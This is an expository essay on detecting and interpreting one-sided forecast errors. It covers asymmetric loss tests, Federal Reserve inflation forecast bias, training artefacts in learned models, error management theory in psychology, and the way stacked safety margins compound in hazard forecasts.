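Even with a large sample, a test for one-sided error can mislead if the missing cases mostly err in one direction. Guler and colleagues analyzed an electronics manufacturer's shipment forecasts but dropped cases with no shipments, even when the forecast was above zero and therefore too high. If 80 of 100 forecasts are too high and 10 of those 80 are for months without shipments, dropping the 10 lowers the share of overestimates from 80% to 78% (70 of 90).

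Sales records can distort a test in the opposite direction. A planner who orders 130 units and records only sales will never record more than 130, even on days when customers wanted 150, so every shortage looks like a perfect prediction. The average error appears to be +32 instead of +30, and the order appears to cover demand on 100% of days instead of 80%. If the planner cuts the order to bring the apparent coverage down to 80%, real shortages will become more common. Recording when the shop sold out would at least show which days are affected.

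## Finding out whether the loss caused the bias

Suppose a planner's demand forecasts were too high 70 times out of 100. A sign test would show that chance is an unlikely explanation, but not whether the planner aimed high because shortages are expensive or misjudged demand.

One approach is to work backwards from the errors to a loss function that would make the forecasts optimal. Under linear loss, the best forecast is a quantile set by the ratio of the penalties for forecasting too low and too high, so the share of outcomes below the forecasts implies that ratio. If 70 of 100 outcomes fall below their forecasts, the penalty per unit for forecasting too low must be 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times the penalty for forecasting too high. The standard error of the share is √(0.7 × 0.3/100), or about 0.05, which gives a 95% interval for the ratio of about 1.6 to 3.8.

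This calculation can't test whether the loss caused the bias, because almost any record of errors implies some ratio. A share of 55% would imply a ratio of 1.2, and a share of 95% would imply a ratio of 19. A planner who read the wrong column of a spreadsheet could also get 70 overestimates, and the implied ratio would still be 2.3. Weighted squared loss has the same problem, though its implied ratio is the total size of the overestimates divided by the total size of the underestimates.

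An independent record of the costs would help. If it shows that a missing unit costs four times as much as a spare one, the planner should have overestimated about 80 times out of 100, and 70 overestimates is significantly too few. Outsiders rarely have such a record, so economists have looked for evidence in the errors.

### Using what the forecaster knew

Elliott, Timmermann and Komunjer (2005), in *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss*, turned the backward calculation into a test. They assume a family of losses, such as all linear losses, but not the ratio between the penalties for over- and under-prediction. If the forecaster used information well, nothing known at the time of the forecast should help predict the slope of the loss at the eventual error. Each known fact therefore gives a condition that the ratio must satisfy. One condition is enough to estimate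 the ratio, and further conditions can show that no single ratio fits.

Suppose two planners each made 50 forecasts after a month of high sales and 50 after a month of low sales. Each planner overestimated demand in 70 of their 100 forecasts.

| | Overestimates after high sales | Overestimates after low sales | Implied cost ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner A | 36 of 50 | 34 of 50 | 2.6 and 2.1 |
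| Planner B | 45 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 9 and 1 |

A ratio of 2.3 fits both halves of planner A's record, since chance alone would produce a gap between the halves at least as wide as the one observed about two times in three. Chance would produce a gap as wide as planner B's less than once in 10,000 times. Unless the costs change with last month's sales, planner B overreacted to high sales.

With more than one condition, the method picks the ratio that comes closest to satisfying all of them, giving more weight to those estimated more precisely. It then compares the remaining misfit with a chi-square distribution that has one degree of freedom fewer than the number of conditions.

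The test can rule out a loss function as the explanation for a bias, but passing it doesn't prove that the planner was being cautious. If the spread of demand never changes, a planner who mistakenly adds the same amount to every forecast will also pass, because they will overestimate equally often after high and low sales.

### Forecasts of US growth

In *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (2005), Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann applied the method to the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly US survey whose participants get no instructions about which errors matter most. They studied 108 people who had each forecast growth in the dollar value of US output for at least 20 quarters. Ninety of them underestimated growth on average, and the average error was −0.60 percentage points at an annual rate.

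The researchers ran their tests with seven sets of known facts, such as a forecaster's previous error. Under symmetric squared loss, between 19 and 56 of the 108 forecasters failed at the 5% level, depending on the set. When the researchers let the ratio of the loss from overestimates to the loss from underestimates vary, seven failed with one set and five with another, close to the five or so expected by chance. Most of the ratios were between 1 and 2.3, which is easier to believe than a ratio of 20.

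The low failure rate is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Elliott and colleagues warn, the test often misses poor use of information when it has only a few dozen forecasts from each person.

They also looked for a link between bias and incentives. The Livingston Survey, another US survey, records where its participants work, and it had enough forecasts to analyze from six academics, 12 industry economists and 15 bank economists. The academics' cost ratios tended to be closest to 1. Tests at the 10% level rejected the combination of symmetric loss and efficient forecasting for six of the bank economists, one of the industry economists and none of the academics. This pattern would be expected if bankers face more lopsided costs, but the groups are tiny. Bank economists may also shade their forecasts to impress clients, which would bias the forecasts even if both kinds of error were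 equally harmful.

An average error of zero doesn't rule out a mistake either. If a planner's costs justify adding 8.4 units to expected demand, but the planner underestimates expected demand by 8.4 units, the errors average zero and an ordinary bias test doesn't detect the mistake.

### Whether the margin grows with uncertainty

Under linear loss, the best margin is a fixed number of standard deviations, so it grows with uncertainty. An error caused by a mistake doesn't have to grow this way. For example, a planner who always forgets to subtract eight returned units will be eight units too high whether demand for the product is steady or erratic.

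Franses, Legerstee and Paap (2011), in *Estimating Loss Functions of Experts*, use this difference to separate the two. For each product, they assume that

average signed error = *b* + *z* × standard deviation,

where *b* is a fixed bias and *z* is the number of standard deviations added because of costs. If demand is normally distributed, *z* gives the cost ratio, Φ(*z*)/(1 − Φ(*z*)). They estimate *b* and *z* by ordinary regression, first dividing each error by the product's standard deviation so that erratic products don't dominate.

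Suppose a planner's errors average +12 units for products with a standard deviation of 10 and +18 for products with a standard deviation of 20. The average error rises by 6 units when the standard deviation rises by 10, so *z* is 0.6 and the fixed bias *b* is 6 units. With a *z* of 0.6, the planner behaves as if a missing unit cost about 2.6 times as much as a spare one.

The data came from a pharmaceutical company based in the Netherlands. Each month, a statistical program forecast sales from past sales, and an expert in each of 35 countries then issued a final forecast. The regression used 24,897 forecasts for 1,038 products, made between 2004 and 2006. The table counts the experts by whether each effect was significant at the 1% level.

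| | No significant fixed bias | Significant fixed bias |
|---|---|---|
| No significant cost asymmetry | 9 | 5 |
| Significant cost asymmetry | 15 | 6 |

On average, the experts behaved as if an underestimate were 1.40 times as bad as an overestimate of the same size, which is equivalent to raising their forecasts by about 0.21 standard deviations. The average ratio for the program's own forecasts was 1.03. This comparison supports the method, because worry about shortages would not have affected the program's forecasts.

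But how the bias is divided between costs and mistakes depends on the assumed loss. Under linear loss, one expert had a significant cost ratio of 1.31 and an insignificant fixed bias of 2.7 units. Under LINEX loss, the same expert had no significant asymmetry and a significant fixed bias of 11.3 units. Franses and colleagues prefer linear loss because the leftover errors failed a check of the model's assumptions for 13 experts under linear loss and 23 under LINEX.

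They also had to assume that each expert was as uncertain as a simple statistical model fitted to the same sales. If the experts thought sales were only half as variable, a margin of 0.21 true standard deviations would be 0.42 of the experts' own standard deviations, and the implied cost ratio would be about 2.0 instead of 1.4.

A bias can grow with uncertainty for reasons other than caution. Some experts may be more optimistic about products whose sales are hard to predict. An error that is a fixed percentage of sales can also produce this pattern, because sales of products that sell more usually vary by more units. Comparing products with the same average sales but different spreads would rule out the percentage error, but not the optimism.

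### Testing without knowing the loss

In *Testable Implications of Forecast Optimality*, Patton and Timmermann (2005) looked for properties that the best forecasts share under many different loss functions. Their tests need assumptions about how the outcome behaves, but an analyst can check those assumptions against data.

If only the mean of the outcome changes over time, the best margin between the forecast and the expected outcome is constant. The errors may then be biased, but today's error shouldn't help predict tomorrow's. If it does, the forecaster failed to use available information, whatever the loss from forecasting too high or too low.

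If the spread also changes but the shape of the distribution doesn't, the best forecast stays at the same quantile, provided that the loss scales as it does under linear or squared loss. Overestimates should then be equally common in calm and volatile periods. A planner with LINEX loss would fail this test even if every forecast were optimal. With *a* = 0.1, the best forecast is the 69% quantile when the standard deviation is 10 and the 84% quantile when it is 20.

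A third option is to fit a very flexible loss and test it with surplus conditions. Patton and Timmermann (2007) did this for the Federal Reserve's forecasts of US growth in *Testing Forecast Optimality under Unknown Loss*. They rejected optimality under any loss that depends only on the error. The forecasts could be optimal if the Fed's loss was greater for overestimates of growth than for underestimates, particularly when growth was low. Guler and colleagues later used quantile regressions on the Fed's growth forecasts and failed to reject a fixed ratio between the two losses, so the conclusion depends on the test.

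Analysts can more easily explain mistaken forecasts as rational if they let the costs of errors vary with economic conditions. Suppose a planner overreacts, forecasting 120 when expected demand is 110, and 80 when it is 90. If demand is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, 84% of the high forecasts and 16% of the low ones will be overestimates. Overreaction is the simpler explanation for this pattern, but an analyst could instead conclude that underestimates cost 5.3 times as much as overestimates when the forecast is high, and that overestimates cost 5.3 times as much as underestimates when it is low.

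Schmidt, Katzfuss and Gneiting (2021), in *Interpretation of point forecasts with unknown directive*, found such exaggeration in the Fed's growth forecasts and in a European weather model's forecasts of rain in London. They argue that only the target of a loss can be inferred from errors, because many losses share the same target. For example, linear loss on demand and linear loss on the logarithm of demand both lead to the 70% quantile if underprediction has weight 7 and overprediction has weight 3. Schmidt and colleagues therefore recommend estimating the target first and then investigating the reasons for it, which could include the forecaster's preferences, unequal access to information or a transformation of the data.

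### The Federal Reserve's inflation forecasts

The Fed's inflation forecasts were generally too low from late 1968 until Paul Volcker became its chairman in 1979, and generally too high from then until mid-1998. In *Bias in Federal Reserve inflation forecasts*, Capistrán (2008) estimated the loss function that would explain both periods. Before Volcker, the Fed forecast as if inflation below its implicit target were worse than inflation above it. From Volcker onwards, inflation above the target seemed to be worse. Under squared loss, commercial forecasts appeared to contain information that the Fed had missed. When Capistrán allowed for asymmetric loss, the Fed's forecasts were consistent with rationality.

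This explanation fits the history, since Volcker's main task was to bring inflation down. But the loss function is inferred from the forecast errors, not from separate evidence of what the Fed feared. Using one change in the loss function to explain one change in bias is also close to solving for a loss function that produces a given bias, which is always possible.

Slow learning would produce the same switch. Suppose inflation rises by 0.2 percentage points a quarter, and a forecaster corrects a quarter of the latest error each time. The forecasts will settle 0.8 points too low. If inflation then falls at the same pace, they will settle 0.8 points too high. Inflation did broadly rise before Volcker and fall after him. A period of stable inflation would distinguish the two explanations, because a slow learner's bias would fade while a cautious forecaster's margin would remain.

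Doubts about a new policy could also cause overestimates. Suppose forecasters in the early 1980s saw a 70% chance that tight policy would last and inflation would be 4%, and a 30% chance that policy would loosen and inflation would be 9%. Their average forecast would be 5.5%. If the policy lasted, their forecasts would be 1.5 points too high year after year, even if the odds were right and overestimates and underestimates were equally harmful.

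Gandrud and Grafström (2015) propose a political explanation in *Inflated Expectations*. They found that Fed staff's inflation forecasts from the 1970s to 2007 were, on average, about 13% too high under Democratic presidents and about 11% too low under Republicans. They attribute this to the staff using a rule of thumb that Democrats accept more inflation in return for lower unemployment. The table compares the direction of error that each explanation implies.

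| Period | Unequal costs | President's party |
|---|---|---|
| Nixon and Ford, 1969–77 | Too low | Too low |
| Carter before Volcker, 1977–79 | Too low | Too high |
| Carter after Volcker's appointment, 1979–81 | Too high | Too high |
| Reagan and Bush, 1981–93 | Too high | Too low |
| Clinton, 1993 to mid-1998 | Too high | Too high |

The two explanations conflict for more than 14 years, so the errors from those years are the most useful for choosing between them. Both studies describe averages, so neither explanation has to hold in every row. The partisan pattern persisted after Gandrud and Grafström controlled for monetary policy and economic conditions, but the only Democratic presidents in the period they studied were Carter and Clinton. With so few changes of party, it is hard to separate the effect of the president's party from the effects of anything else that differed between those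 years.

Newer evidence gives little support to the idea that Fed staff are unusually afraid of underestimating inflation. Chudik and Martínez García, in *Fed's forecasting edge ebbed prepandemic, persisted in downside inflation surprises*, compared 318 staff forecasts from 1980 to 2019 with the consensus of private forecasters. Average accuracy was almost the same. But the worst 5% of underestimates were at least 2.17 percentage points too low for the staff, compared with 1.60 for the private consensus. The worst 10% of overestimates were at least 1.84 points too high for the staff and 2.04 for the consensus. If the staff had worried more than private forecasters about underestimating inflation, their underestimates should have been smaller and their overestimates larger. Half of this period falls after the years Capistrán studied, though, so the weight the Fed gives to each kind of error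 may have changed.

According to the San Francisco Fed's *Examining the Performance of FOMC Inflation Forecasts* (2024), the Fed policymakers' own inflation projections were mostly too high for 2012–2020 and too low for 2021–2023. The projections for each year started near the Fed's 2% target and then moved mostly in one direction as data came in. This suggests slow adjustment, because a forecaster who makes full use of news shouldn't need to keep revising in the same direction. The policymakers also assume that policy will be what they consider appropriate, which tends to bring their long-range projections back to 2%.

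Two of the San Francisco Fed's results are less informative than they seem. It reports a significant bias in each period, but it divides the periods at the point when inflation surged, and grouping forecasts by outcome can make even ideal ones look biased. It also found that errors shrank as revisions accumulated, but this is partly arithmetic. If the first projection is 2% and inflation turns out to be 4.6%, a total upward revision of 1 point leaves an error of 1.6 points and a revision of 2 points leaves 0.6, however well the forecasters used the news.

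### Causes that mimic a loss effect in learned models

A model's developer usually knows which loss the model was trained on, but that loss may not have caused the bias, because several common features of training data have similar effects.

| Cause | Direction of bias | How it shows itself |
|---|---|---|
| Training on logarithms and converting predictions back without correction | Too low | Errors average zero on the logarithmic scale |
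| Capped labels | Too low | Errors are concentrated where predictions approach the cap |
| Missing cases | Depends on which cases are missing | Bias is absent for the kinds of case in the training data but present in the full population |
| Shift between training and use | Depends on the change | Bias is absent on held-out data from the training period and begins at a particular date or with a new group |

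The bias from training on logarithms is the easiest to mistake for a deliberate margin. A model trained with squared error on the logarithm of cost learns the average logarithm. If costs are lognormal, exponentiating that average gives the median cost, which is below the mean. The predictions are 12% below the mean when the standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.5, and 39% below when it is 1. The bias therefore grows with uncertainty, as a deliberate margin would.

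Surplus conditions may not expose it either. Suppose the standard deviation of the logarithm is 1 for every case. An analyst who assumes weighted squared loss will conclude that overestimates are 3.7 times as harmful as underestimates, and that ratio will fit every subgroup. An analyst who assumes linear loss will find that half the predictions are too high and conclude that the two errors are equally harmful. Neither ratio measures the actual harm. The training code would show which loss was used.

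A cap on the training data causes an error that grows as expected demand approaches the cap. Suppose demand has a standard deviation of 10 units, and a shop that never stocks more than 110 units trains a model on its sales. The model's predictions will be too low by about 0.1 units when expected demand is 90, 0.8 when it is 100 and 4.0 when it is 110. An asymmetric loss would cause the same error in all three cases, because the spread of demand is the same.

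Counting the records often reveals missing cases. If a product sells 10 units on half of all days and none on the rest, average demand is 5 units a day. A model trained on a file that omits the days without sales will predict 10, but the file will have only half as many rows as there were days.

A bias can also appear after training, when a system acts on whichever option has the highest estimate, because that estimate is often high partly by luck.

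The most direct test is to retrain the model with a symmetric loss, keeping the data and settings the same, and compare the two models' predictions. The outcomes aren't needed, because each outcome cancels out when one model's error is subtracted from the other's. This cancellation also makes the comparison much more sensitive than a test on a single model's errors. If the differences between the two models' predictions have a standard deviation of 5 cycles, detecting a 2-cycle shift in predicted engine life takes about 50 engines instead of about 600.

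Each version needs several training runs, because random starting values can also shift the predictions. If the average gap matches the margin that the asymmetric loss should produce, the loss explains that part of the bias. For example, the NASA score should produce a margin of −4.9 cycles when errors have a standard deviation of 17.5 cycles. Any bias in the model trained on squared error must have another cause.

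## Judging one-sided error in evolved and human judgement

A developer can test whether a model's loss caused its bias by retraining the model with a symmetric loss, but nobody can rerun natural selection to test a bias that people or animals may have inherited. In natural selection, the penalty for an error is fewer offspring, so selection should favor animals that more often make whichever error has usually done less harm to reproduction.

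Error management theory applies this reasoning to the human mind. The psychologists Martie Haselton and David Buss proposed it in 2000 to explain how men and women misread each other in courtship. They argued that men evolved to overestimate women's sexual interest because a missed opportunity left ancestral men with fewer offspring than a rejection did. They also argued that women evolved to underestimate men's willingness to commit because abandonment during pregnancy could be fatal to the child. In 2006 Haselton and Daniel Nettle extended the theory to the perception of danger, judgements of other people and flattering views of oneself.

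Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues (2013), in *The evolution of error*, found the same logic in fields from animal foraging to international relations. In one model, animals that overestimated the risk of meeting a predator survived better than those that judged it correctly or underestimated it. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the theory could apply to most, if not all, psychological biases, because the two errors are almost never exactly equally bad.

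That breadth makes the theory hard to test. If one error is worse than its opposite in every kind of judgement, the theory predicts some bias in nearly all of them, and a researcher who finds a bias can usually think of a reason why the opposite error would have harmed our ancestors more. Inferring a planner's costs from the planner's errors has the same weakness, but the planner's accounts, if any exist, can be used to check the inference.

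### The smoke-detector case

The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse compared the body's defenses to a smoke detector. A false alarm over burnt toast is a nuisance, but a missed fire can kill. If a miss does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, reacting minimizes expected harm whenever the probability of danger exceeds 1/101, or about 1%. When the probability is just above that threshold, about 99 alarms in 100 are false.

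The overall share of false alarms also depends on how good the evidence is. Suppose a deer hears 10,000 rustles, and a predator causes 100 of them. Loudness is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 around a mean of 0 for harmless rustles and 2 for predators. The deer knows all this and works out the probability of a predator from the loudness of each rustle. The loss is 1 for fleeing needlessly and 100 for failing to flee from a predator.

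| When the deer flees | Predators missed | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a predator is more likely than not | 90 | 5 | About 9,030 |
| When the probability exceeds 1/101 | 16 | 1,583 | About 3,160 |

The jumpier deer makes about 17 times as many mistakes as the calmer one, but its total loss is about a third as large. About 95% of the times it flees, there is no threat.

Coughing may work the same way. McKay and Efferson cite Nesse's observation that suppressing a cough with medicine often does little harm, which suggests that many coughs are false alarms. They see no need to assume that the body misjudges the danger, since a cough does much less harm than an infection.

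Even a modest difference between the losses from the two errors can have a large effect. The threshold is 50% when the losses are equal, 33% when one is twice the other, 9% at ten times and 1% at 100 times. Going from equal losses to a ratio of two lowers the threshold by 17 percentage points, while going from a ratio of ten to 100 lowers it by only 8.

### Why costly misses don't explain false beliefs

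A second deer flees only when it thinks a predator is more likely than not, but its estimate of the odds is always 100 times too high. When the true probability is 2%, this deer puts it at about 67%. When the true probability is 1/101, it puts it at 50%. It will therefore flee from the same rustles as a deer with accurate beliefs and a threshold of 1/101, and the two will have the same number of offspring.

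The main objection to error management theory as an account of belief is that it explains biased action without explaining false belief. If misses do more harm than false alarms, an animal will flee too often, but this requires only a low threshold for action. McKay and Efferson argue that Haselton and Nettle hid the problem by defining the adoption of a belief as "behaving or reasoning as if the corresponding proposition were true". Under that definition, a man who approaches a woman while nearly certain that she will turn him down counts as believing that she is interested. The theory then adds little to expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under uncertainty, which already makes it rational to risk minor errors to avoid serious ones.

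Haselton and Nettle point out that it is safer to expect an approaching object too early than too late. McKay and Efferson reply that it is better still to judge the arrival time correctly and prepare early. An accurate judgement can also serve other decisions, as in the example of the general and the enemy army.

### The missing constraint

McKay and Efferson leave open the possibility that false beliefs evolved, but they argue that the theory must also assume that some constraint kept selection from producing fully accurate beliefs. For example, if people are bound to misjudge arrival times, those who expect things too early should do better than those who expect them too late.

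The constraint must limit accuracy and also prevent the threshold for action from compensating for the error. Otherwise, a person whose estimates always ran one second late could correct for this by preparing one second sooner. If the deer's threshold were stuck at 50%, perhaps because the same brain circuit governed decisions in which both errors were equally harmful, a false belief would be its best available solution, since exaggerating the odds a hundredfold would cut its losses from about 9,030 to 3,160.

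McKay and Efferson offer two candidates. One is that a general-purpose mind can't improve its judgement in one area without harming it in another. This fits badly with the view of many evolutionary psychologists that the mind consists of specialized modules, which selection could adjust separately. The other is that the neural circuitry for accurate inference would take too many resources to build and run.

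Johnson and colleagues give a longer list of reasons why biased beliefs might evolve. Animals may lack information about costs and probabilities, or be unable to process it. A biased belief may use less energy than a careful calculation, or produce a faster response. It may also have been easier to evolve from existing brain machinery. Or evolution may have reached a fairly good solution and been unable to get to a better one without passing through worse ones.

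These limits are plausible, but most would favor a low threshold just as much as a false belief. A deer that bolts at any rustle saves time and energy whether it overestimates the danger or has a low threshold for fleeing. Supporters of evolved false beliefs would have to show that distorting the belief required fewer resources, was faster or was easier to evolve than lowering the threshold. Johnson and colleagues also cite evidence that people are poor at updating probabilities, which shows that accuracy has limits but not that the resulting errors fall on the less harmful side.

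### Looking for the belief itself

An experiment can detect a false belief only if that belief leads to a different choice than an accurate belief would. McKay and Efferson show how easily an experiment can fail to meet this condition, using a 2009 study by Andreas Wilke and Clark Barrett. Participants searched for resources such as fruit in a computer game and guessed whether each attempt would succeed. They tended to guess that streaks would continue, as if fruit grew in clumps, although the computer generated the results like coin tosses. The payoffs for the two kinds of correct guess were equal, so unequal costs couldn't explain the guesses. But every way of guessing coin tosses earns the same on average, so even a participant who knew the results were random had no reason to avoid betting on streaks.

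McKay and Efferson suggest telling participants in advance that a sequence contains exactly 50 successes and 50 failures. After two successes, the chance of a third is 48/98, or 49%, so someone with accurate beliefs should bet on failure. Anyone who kept betting on streaks would lose money, which would be much better evidence of a false belief.

Courtship studies can compare people who have seen the same events. In an experiment published by Antonia Abbey in 1982, hidden observers watched men and women talk in pairs, and male observers saw more sexual interest in the women than female observers did. If both sexes had the same information, at least one must have been wrong on average, but the comparison doesn't show which. McKay and Efferson add that men and women may bring different past experience to the same conversation.

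Fox (2024), in *Error management theory and the ability to bias belief and doubt*, accepts that people may inherit biases of perception, such as hearing approaching objects as closer than receding ones at the same distance. But he argues that they learn biases about things they can't directly perceive, such as another person's honesty. He thinks people inherit only the ability to demand more or less evidence, depending on what they have learned about the consequences of being wrong. He cites studies in which women past menopause, and women who strongly wanted a committed relationship, did not show the usual doubt about men's intentions.

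That pattern fits learning, but it also fits an inherited bias that responds to age or circumstances. Another of Fox's examples has the same ambiguity as the two deer. He describes a lottery player who knows that a ticket will almost certainly lose but doubts that it will lose enough to keep it. He attributes this to an extremely high standard of evidence, but a player with perfectly accurate beliefs would also keep the ticket, because keeping it costs nothing.

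### Separating costs, inherited bias and imitation

Efferson and colleagues built a model in which present losses, an evolved bias and social learning can each produce errors, then ran an experiment with the same structure. In the model, people take turns judging which of two situations they are in, such as whether an object on a path is a snake or a stick. Each person gets a private, unreliable signal and sees what earlier people chose. People are unaware of the evolved bias, which makes some signals look like evidence of a snake when they aren't.

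Making one error worse than the other changed people's choices in the model but not their beliefs. People often treated the object as a snake while thinking it was probably a stick. A bias toward seeing snakes did change beliefs, but it had to be strong to lead them steadily away from the truth. In some simulations, people thought their signals were right 60% of the time, but the bias made a stick look like a snake 90% of the time. Belief in the snake could then grow from one person to the next even though the object was a stick.

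A weaker bias had a smaller effect. If people think that signals are 90% reliable and the bias raises the rate of false snake signals from 10% to 20%, the average belief in a snake still falls whenever it is above one in eight. Beliefs never settle on the truth, but they usually move towards it. Efferson and colleagues conclude that researchers are most likely to detect a bias when people's beliefs are already close to accurate, because the evidence can outweigh the bias when beliefs are less accurate.

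The experiment took place at the University of Zurich, with 670 people in 20 sessions. In each round, a participant chosen as monitor rolled a die out of sight. A 1 or 2 made the hidden state red, and any other number made it blue. The others, usually 34 people, then guessed the color in turn, each after seeing a private signal that was right 60% of the time. Each session had five rounds, which gave 100 sequences of guesses. The researchers varied three features between sessions:

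- **Costs.** In half the conditions, a correct guess earned 3 Swiss francs and a wrong one lost 3. In the others, the stakes rose to 6 francs when the state was red, so wrongly guessing blue cost twice as much as wrongly guessing red.
- **Wording.** The neutral instructions told people that their income would rise or fall. The alternative told them "we will reward you" or "we will punish you", but only for the red state. This was meant to trigger a supposed evolved tendency to detect unseen agents, since overlooking a hidden enemy would have been more dangerous than imagining one.
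- **Social information.** Some groups saw all the earlier guesses in their sequence, and others saw none.

Costs had by far the largest effect. Across all groups, the share of red guesses rose from 16.9% with equal costs to 58.8% with unequal ones. People made fewer mistakes in the rare red state and more in the common blue state.

Accurate beliefs are enough to explain most of this shift. The true probability of red was 43% after a red signal and 25% after a blue one. With equal costs, someone maximizing expected earnings should guess red only when its probability is above 50%, so they should never guess red. With unequal costs the threshold drops to 33%, so they should guess red after every red signal, or about 47% of the time. In the groups with neutral wording and no social information, the share of red guesses rose from 14% to 55%. People guessed red somewhat too often under both sets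 of costs, but the increase of 41 percentage points is close to the 47 that accurate beliefs would produce.

The wording about reward and punishment had no detectable effect on choices. With equal costs and no social information, it raised the share of red guesses by an estimated 2.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −21 to +6.5. That rules out a large increase in this setting but not a modest one. Efferson and colleagues acknowledge that people may have an evolved bias towards detecting agents, and that the change of wording may have been too weak to activate it. The result therefore neither supports nor refutes such a bias.

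Seeing earlier guesses strongly influenced individuals but barely changed the average share of red guesses. When the share of earlier red guesses was 10 percentage points higher, the next person was about 7 points more likely to guess red. With equal costs, nearly everyone still chose blue. With unequal costs, the higher stakes for red exactly offset its lower probability, so neither color was favored at the start. Early guesses could then lead a whole group toward either color, and some groups converged on the wrong one.

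An auditor who studied only one of those groups would find strongly one-sided errors and might attribute them to an asymmetric loss function or a shared inherited bias. Comparing groups would help, because imitation can push groups in opposite directions under the same loss function, while an inherited bias should push them all the same way.

### When people are asked for one number

People may also err to one side because of how they choose a single number from a range of possibilities. Dietvorst (2025), in *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions*, ran 16 studies of how members of the public make and judge predictions. Participants cared a lot about the difference between being exactly right and slightly wrong, but less about the difference between a large error and a larger one. People with such preferences will often predict the most likely outcome, or mode, instead of the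 mean.

In one study, about 250 people saw how many spotted petals each of 35 flowers had and predicted the number on the next one. The mean number of spotted petals was 3.2, the median 4 and the mode 5, which was also the maximum. About 68% of participants predicted 5 or close to it. Someone who always predicts 5 will overestimate by an average of 1.8 petals and never underestimate, even if they consider both errors equally bad.

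The direction of the error depends on the shape of the distribution. In another study, a flight's average departure time was about 6:18, but the most common time was 6:10, because a few long delays raised the average. The most popular prediction was 6:10, which is about eight minutes too early on average. An analyst might conclude that people are optimistic about flights and overestimate petals, when in both cases people had picked the most likely value.

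Confusion about the figures doesn't seem to explain these answers. The results were much the same among people who could state the mean accurately, and in the two studies that measured skill with numbers, those who scored higher were more likely to predict a mode. The wording of the question may have mattered, though, because asking what the next flower will have could sound like a request for the most likely number.

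A study with money at stake avoids this problem. About 500 people watched two models make nine practice predictions, then chose one to determine their bonus. The first model was exactly right six times but made errors of 3, 7 and 11 on the other three predictions. The second minimized squared error and was never exactly right. The bonus fell by one cent for each unit of squared error, and 87% of people chose the first model even though it paid about $1.01 on average, compared with about $1.07 for the second.

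People cared about more than perfect predictions. In a further study, 92% preferred a model that was always off by 1 to a model that was exactly right twice in ten attempts but off by 4 or 8 the other eight times.

None of these studies tested whether people mind overestimates more than underestimates, so we can't tell from them whether ordinary people have asymmetric losses. Dietvorst assumed that errors of the same size count equally in both directions, and describes this assumption as a convenience. The studies do show that a gap between people's predictions and the average outcome isn't enough to show that their losses are asymmetric.

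Dietvorst applies this to a 1978 study in which students predicted that they would live ten years longer than average. The study's author interpreted this as a self-serving illusion. In the United States in 2015, the mean age at death was 78.9, but the most common age was 87. A student who predicted the most common age would therefore exceed the mean by about eight years without any illusion. The 2015 figures may not match those for the 1970s, so they show only that this explanation is plausible.

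### Learning from good and bad news

People may also acquire a one-sided error by learning more from some surprises than from others. Lefebvre and colleagues reported in 2017 that people who repeatedly chose between uncertain rewards seemed to learn more from better-than-expected results than from worse-than-expected ones. This difference in learning rates would leave their estimates above the true average, as with the demand estimate that moved further up than down.

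Researchers usually can't observe these rates directly, so they infer them by fitting a learning model to choices. Critics dispute whether the inequality is real or an artefact of the fitting. One possible source of error is a simple habit of repeating the last choice, which looks like learning from success after a good result and like ignoring failure after a bad one.

An example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose a person thinks two options each pay 1 franc half the time and nothing otherwise, and so values each at 0.5 francs. The person tries one and moves its estimated value 20% of the way towards the result, to 0.6 after a win or 0.4 after a loss. If each difference of 0.1 between the estimates raises the log-odds of choosing the option with the higher estimate by 0.5, the person will repeat the choice 62% of the time after a win and 38% after a loss.

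If the person also has a habit that raises the log-odds of repeating any choice by 0.4, the two figures become 71% and 48%. An analyst whose model leaves out the habit has to explain both figures by learning alone. Even with the correct figure for how strongly values affect choices, the analyst will estimate a learning rate of 36% from wins and 4% from losses. The person seems to learn nine times as much from wins as from losses, although the true rates are equal.

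Including a repetition habit in the model can correct this if the model describes the habit well and there are enough choices to distinguish the habit from learning. Much of the dispute is about how much inequality remains after this correction.

Asking people what they believe would provide separate evidence. In the example, someone who really learned at rates of 36% and 4% would come to think that an option paying out half the time paid out about 90% of the time. Someone with equal learning rates and a strong habit would keep choosing the same option but estimate its chance of paying out at around 50%. Researchers would have to ask for that percentage, because a person asked to predict the next payment might just name the more likely result.

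## Issuing and combining forecasts of hazards and AI progress

Several people often handle a hazard forecast before anyone acts on it, and each may add a safety margin. Suppose a hydrologist expects a river to peak at 4.0 meters, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 0.5 meters. To be safe, the hydrologist reports the 90% quantile, 4.64 meters. The county's emergency office mistakes that for a best guess and adds another 0.64 meters. A site manager does the same and builds a barrier for a peak of 5.92 meters. Each of them meant to accept a 1-in-10 chance of a higher peak, but under the hydrologist's distribution the chance is about 1 in 17,000.

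The hydrologist can prevent this by publishing the whole distribution, or at least by stating which quantile each figure represents. For example, the notice could give a median peak of 4.0 meters and a 10% chance of a peak above 4.64 meters. It should also include the relative losses used to choose the quantile. Under linear loss, the 90% quantile suits only someone who loses nine times as much from each centimeter of unexpected water as from each centimeter of unused barrier. Only the person making the decision should add a margin, and they should add it only once.

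Averaging forecasts does not remove a margin they share. If five hydrologists all report their 90% quantiles, the average is 0.64 meters above the expected peak. If two report medians and three report 90% quantiles, the average is the 78% quantile, which none of them reported. Whoever combines the forecasts should therefore ask everyone for a distribution, or for the same quantile.

### How safety margins multiply

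Many risk estimates multiply several factors together. The cancer risk from a pollutant, for instance, depends on how much of it factories emit, how much people take in and how harmful each unit is. Suppose these three factors are independent and log-normal with equal spread, and an analyst sets each at its 95th percentile.

On a logarithmic scale, each factor is then 1.645 standard deviations above its median. The logarithm of the product is the sum of the factors' logarithms, so it is 3 × 1.645 = 4.93 single-factor standard deviations above its median. The standard deviation of the sum is only √3, or 1.73, times that of one factor, because a high value of one factor often coincides with a low value of another. The estimate is therefore 4.93/1.73 = 2.85 standard deviations above the median, near the 99.8th percentile. The chance that the true risk is higher is about 1 in 450, rather than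 the 1 in 20 the analyst wanted.

Setting each factor at its 83rd percentile would put the product at its 95th. A more general method is to draw a random value for each factor, multiply the values, repeat this many times and read the 95th percentile from the results. The simulation has to include any correlation between the factors. If they always rose and fell together, multiplying their 95th percentiles would give exactly the 95th percentile of the product.

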